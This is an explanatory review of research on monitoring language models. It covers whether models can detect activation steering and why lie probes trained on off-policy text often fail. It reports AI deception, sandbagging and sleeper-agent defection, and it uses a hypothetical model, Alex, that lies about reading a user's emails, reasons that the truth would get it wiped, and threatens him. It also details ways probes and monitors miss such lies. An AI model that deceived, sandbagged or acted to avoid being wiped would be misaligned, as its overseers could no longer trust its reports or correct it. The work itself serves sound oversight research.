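Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a statistical reason to expect that a model could learn to detect steering. For a given prompt x, suppose the natural activations vary around an average μ(x) in a bell-shaped distribution, with covariance Σ describing their spread in each direction. Steering changes an activation H to

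H′ = H + αv

where v is the vector and α is the strength. If a detector knows v, μ(x) and Σ, the best statistic it can use is

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H′ − μ(x))

This measures how far the activation has moved along v, giving more weight to directions in which natural activations vary little. The detector reports steering when s passes a threshold. How well this works depends on the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

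Two vectors of the same length can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Suppose the natural activations have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and vary independently in the two. Adding a vector of length 2 gives an SNR of 0.5 in the first direction and 4 in the second. With a threshold halfway between the steered and unsteered averages, the detector is wrong about 40% of the time for the first direction and 2% for the second.

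The SNR is also the Mahalanobis distance between the steered activation and the original one. Under these assumptions, a steering vector that causes more divergence by that measure is easier to detect. The argument shows that the activations contain enough information for a detector. A network can compute such a statistic in a forward pass, but the argument doesn't show that an ordinary model does so.

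### Training models to detect it

Rivera and Africa used 500 concepts to fine-tune seven models to report injections, then tested them on 121 new concepts. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false positives. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%.

The results fit the signal-to-noise argument in two ways. Detection had a fairly sharp threshold, with Gemma 2 9B detecting almost no injections below a strength of 1 but more than 90% at a strength of 2. Detection also depended on direction when the researchers kept length constant. Gemma detected most vectors made by other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3.

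Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to recognise a particular family of vectors, not anomalies in general. The training data may have encouraged this, because it included random vectors as a separate category. Gemma correctly rejected such vectors 94% of the time. A model that learned to detect steering in another way might generalise differently.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 82.8%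 to 13.0%, and Qwen's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% even without steering. These models are therefore a poor guide to how a capable model would behave if it could detect steering without such damage.

The findings also suggest that random features of the same length, like those Anthropic used with Sonnet 4.5, may not be adequate control vectors. Both the signal-to-noise formula and Lindsey's results with random vectors indicate that two vectors of equal length may not be equally noticeable. A better control would be an irrelevant concept that has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the tested vector, or that the model reports roughly as often when a researcher asks about injections in a separate run. If steering with that concept also changed how often Alex threatened Kyle, at least part of the effect would probably come from the disturbance and not from removing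 the belief the researcher targeted.

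## Training probes on text the model did not write

A probe only reads a model's activations, so unlike steering, it gives the model nothing to detect. The off-policy step is in the probe's training data. For a behaviour such as lying, the model itself has often written few or none of the training examples.

### Training a lie probe

Most lie probes are logistic regressions. If a is the average of the model's activations over its response at one layer, the probe computes

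P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·a − b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the number b so that lies score high and honest responses score low. The researcher then sets a threshold, often at the score that only 1% of harmless responses exceed. Because this procedure doesn't define a lie, the probe will use any difference in the activations that helps separate the two sets, including differences that come from the text's length, its tone or the writer's habits.

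Training examples are easy to collect for a probe that predicts a model's final answer, because the model gives an answer every time. Examples of lying are much harder to collect. If a model lied often enough in normal use to fill a training set, its developer would probably retrain it before working out how to monitor it. Researchers therefore write lies by hand, take them from other models or instruct the model to lie.

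*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that rules out the simplest differences in wording. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the researcher puts the same factual statement into the model's turn twice, once after a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the words that make the sentence true or false.

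The words are identical in both cases, so the probe can't use them to tell the cases apart. But the model never decides to deceive anyone. The probe learns how an instruction to pretend changes the activations over a few neutral words, and the researcher hopes that a real lie changes activations in a similar way.

### Reading a lie and choosing to write one

Suppose Kyle asks Alex, a language model, whether it has read his private emails, and it has. Alex writes "No" in one run, and a researcher writes "No" in Alex's turn in another. If all the earlier text is the same, the activations over that word are the same too, as with any prefill. Any difference in activations between a lie Alex chose and one the researcher wrote must come from the earlier text.

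In practice, forced and chosen lies usually occur in very different contexts. Before a chosen lie, Alex may have reasoned that the truth would get it wiped, and its activations already favour "No". A researcher typically inserts a forced lie where Alex was about to tell the truth. The word is then much more surprising than in most chosen lies, and the model represents that surprise, as G. and Lindsey found. A probe trained on forced lies and natural honest answers could therefore separate them by detecting surprise, and it would then miss most chosen lies. A lie that Alex sampled by chance, when it would nearly always have told the truth, would be an exception because it would look much like a forced one.

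*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) makes a related point about activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Part of an oracle's training is to predict nearby text from those activations. If the text comes from the web, the earlier words may be enough to predict what follows, with little need for information about what the model is thinking. Replacing web text with the model's own reasoning raised the oracle's average chance-adjusted score over three training runs from 0.244 to 0.274, a small gain in the expected direction.

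### Which behaviours carry over

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) compares sources of training data for probes of eight behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The training responses came either from a different model or from the same model behaving naturally, under an incentive, or under an explicit instruction. Text the model writes when instructed to lie is on-policy for that prompt, but the prompt isn't part of normal use.

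The source of the responses affected the probes' performance, more for some behaviours than for others. Probes that generalised from off-policy text to incentivised behaviour also tended to generalise to natural behaviour. Kirch and colleagues used this pattern to predict that probes for deception and sandbagging may fail in real monitoring. This prediction is weaker evidence than an observed failure on natural lies, but researchers lack examples of such lies. Changing the domain lowered scores even more than changing who wrote the text, and the drop was largest for deception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that off-policy examples from the right domain are better than on-policy examples from the wrong one.

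The variation may arise partly because some properties belong to the text and others to the model's relation to it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise when an interaction could lead to significant harm, and the probes generalised robustly to varied real conversations. A model can work out from a conversation's content whether it is high-stakes, whoever wrote it, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

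That distinction doesn't explain every success. In 2024, Anthropic trained probes on generic pairs in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes predicted when its "sleeper agent" models would act on a hidden goal, with AUROC scores above 99%, even though the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic had deliberately trained these models to defect, and that training may have made defection easier to detect in the activations than a one-off lie.

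If the lies come from one model and the honest answers from another, a detector can learn to recognise which model wrote the text. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found this in detectors that look for sandbagging in embeddings of a model's text. Recall was 89% when the test mixed models but 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The detectors could also separate two models' honest answers. They didn't read activations, but a probe could fail in the same way, and an easy test is to check whether it also separates honest answers from two models.

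### High scores and what happened to them

The instruction-pair probe initially seemed to overcome these difficulties. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging, which are very different from the short facts it was trained on. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, it flagged at least 96% of deceptive ones.

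In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the second figure only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the described method. The method averages the scores within each response and sets the threshold on those averages, whereas the code pooled the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

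The ranking was also fragile. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of the model's own responses. It scored 0.689 on average, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. When they instead trained a probe on examples from each test set, nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples. The activations in those sets therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but training on off-policy examples mostly did not produce a probe that used it.

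A score of 0.374 is worse than chance, so in that set the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The set tests whether a model under pressure will contradict facts it knows. In one case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully confirms that the company knew about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth where the role calls for a lie.

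They also trained 2,000 probes to find out which training choices mattered. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the set of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The 2.5% figure is good evidence that the subject of the facts matters little. It is weaker evidence that the probes detect intention, because every set consisted of brief factual statements, while the instructions varied much more. The original probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

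### A new topic or a new situation

*Rift* (2026) tested a probe on lies that differed from its training data only in topic. The probe was trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All the lies followed one template, which the paper acknowledges the probe may have learned to recognise. Even so, the probe still worked on new topics when the form of the lie stayed the same.

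Detecting deception in a new situation is much harder. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on three other scenarios from the collection that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. For comparison, they also trained probes on the test scenarios. The table gives AUROC scores.

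| Test scenario | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading (confirmation) | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Both kinds of probe were applied to deceptive responses from the same collection, so switching from off-policy to on-policy text is unlikely to have caused the gap. Yoo and Skapars traced it to the directions the probe relies on. They took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most and used labelled examples from each test scenario to select 8 to 15 of them. A probe restricted to those directions, but still trained only on role-play, scored 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained a contrast that carried over to the test scenarios, but ordinary training gave more weight to contrasts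 that worked only for role-play.

Choosing the directions this way requires labelled lies from the new scenario, which a developer usually won't have. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and judge which ones would generalise. That raised the score to 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

These results help to reconcile the large domain effect that Kirch and colleagues found with the small effect of changing the facts. Lying about whales can be nearly the same act as lying about history. But concealing an illegal trade from a manager differs from deliberately failing a test in format, motive and what the model has to hide, and a probe can use any of these differences as a shortcut.

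### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues studied another change, from prompted lies to lies learned through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version believes the user is female. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but claims to have no information about the user's gender. They kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed the belief, because a model that has merely learned to repeat a denial may not be lying.

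Cooney and colleagues trained a new instruction-pair probe for each model. The probes' median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52, close to chance, on lies the models had been trained to tell. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probes still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times in four, so part of the failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using harmless chat responses.

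When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, without any special training, the probe's balanced accuracy was also at chance, with an AUROC of 0.68. Fine-tuning was therefore not the only cause of the probe's failure on this kind of lie.

A second probe, trained on the model's own responses, did better. The model wrote answers under instructions to be honest, to lie and later confess, or to lie and keep lying. The researchers then asked it whether it had lied and trained the probe on the activations at its yes-or-no answer. This probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the trained lies, so fine-tuning probably reduced its performance. Comparing the two probes can't isolate the benefit of on-policy text, because they read activations at different points and use different questions.

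A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues note that this score is partly an artefact, because they had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

### Training on the model's own lies

If off-policy text were the main problem, training on a model's own lies should largely solve it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They created 12 settings that tempt open-weight models to lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Some models misrepresented a company's product recall. Others played chess badly after a warning that winning too much would get them deleted, or invented reasons for an answer they had copied from a marked option.

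The researchers tested whether a false statement was a lie by asking the question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and looking for a contradiction between the two answers. GPT-5, which was given the correct answers, checked the candidates and changed about a quarter of the labels.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors instead of training probes. Each model read a transcript and answered whether it had lied. The researchers trained the models on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

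On-policy data therefore did not solve the problem. The detectors transferred best between similar lies. A detector trained on the model's false claims that it couldn't handle ASCII art also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model again pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. A model may have no access to why it gave an answer, so it can't learn to report the cause. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user when unsure. Playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes, in which case an answer that contradicts the one it gives without the role is not a lie. The last two would make the labels wrong, and a detector trained on wrong labels will learn something other than lying, even if the model wrote all the text.

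The first explanation applies mainly to detectors that ask a model about itself. A probe could find a cause in the activations even if the model can't report it, so the study doesn't rule out that probes trained on the same lies would do better. The study also doesn't measure how much on-policy text helped, because it mainly compares familiar lies with unfamiliar ones.

### Testing on lies that occur naturally

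A high score on off-policy examples shows that the probe can read the property in those examples, which is the weakest of the claims behind "the model represents X". To find out whether the probe tracks the same property in the model's ordinary state, a researcher has to test it on cases where nobody told the model to lie or wrote any of its turn for it. Testing on a variety of artificial cases is a poor substitute. EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 and later ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one.

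Natural cases need matched controls too. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and half that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three other models, given only the text, separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROC scores of 0.66 to 0.76, because they tended to answer the same questions correctly as Gemma. A probe might likewise learn to detect easy questions instead of detecting that the model is hiding the answer. Comparing lies with honest answers to equally easy questions would expose this.

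The few natural lies that a developer finds are also valuable for training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten lies that Llama 3.3 70B itself told under pressure. Using hundreds of honest responses, rather than only as many as there were lies, raised AUROC by 0.055 on average for the best probes. In a separate test on spam, adding one synthetic example for each of the few real ones helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones. Expanding the set ten- or twentyfold with synthetic examples made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the model that wrote those examples.

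A lie used in training can't also serve as an independent test. Suppose a developer has 50 confirmed natural lies, trains the probe on 10 and tests it on the other 40. If the probe catches 30 of the 40, its estimated recall is 75%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it is better evidence of how well the probe would work for monitoring the model than 98% recall on thousands of lies the model didn't write.

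A developer who has no examples of natural lies can't estimate recall this way. If a probe trained on forced lies never flags Alex in a month of ordinary work, Alex may have been honest, or it may have lied in a way the probe doesn't detect. Checking a random sample of the responses that the probe passed could reveal common lies that it missed, but would probably not catch a lie told once in 100,000 responses.
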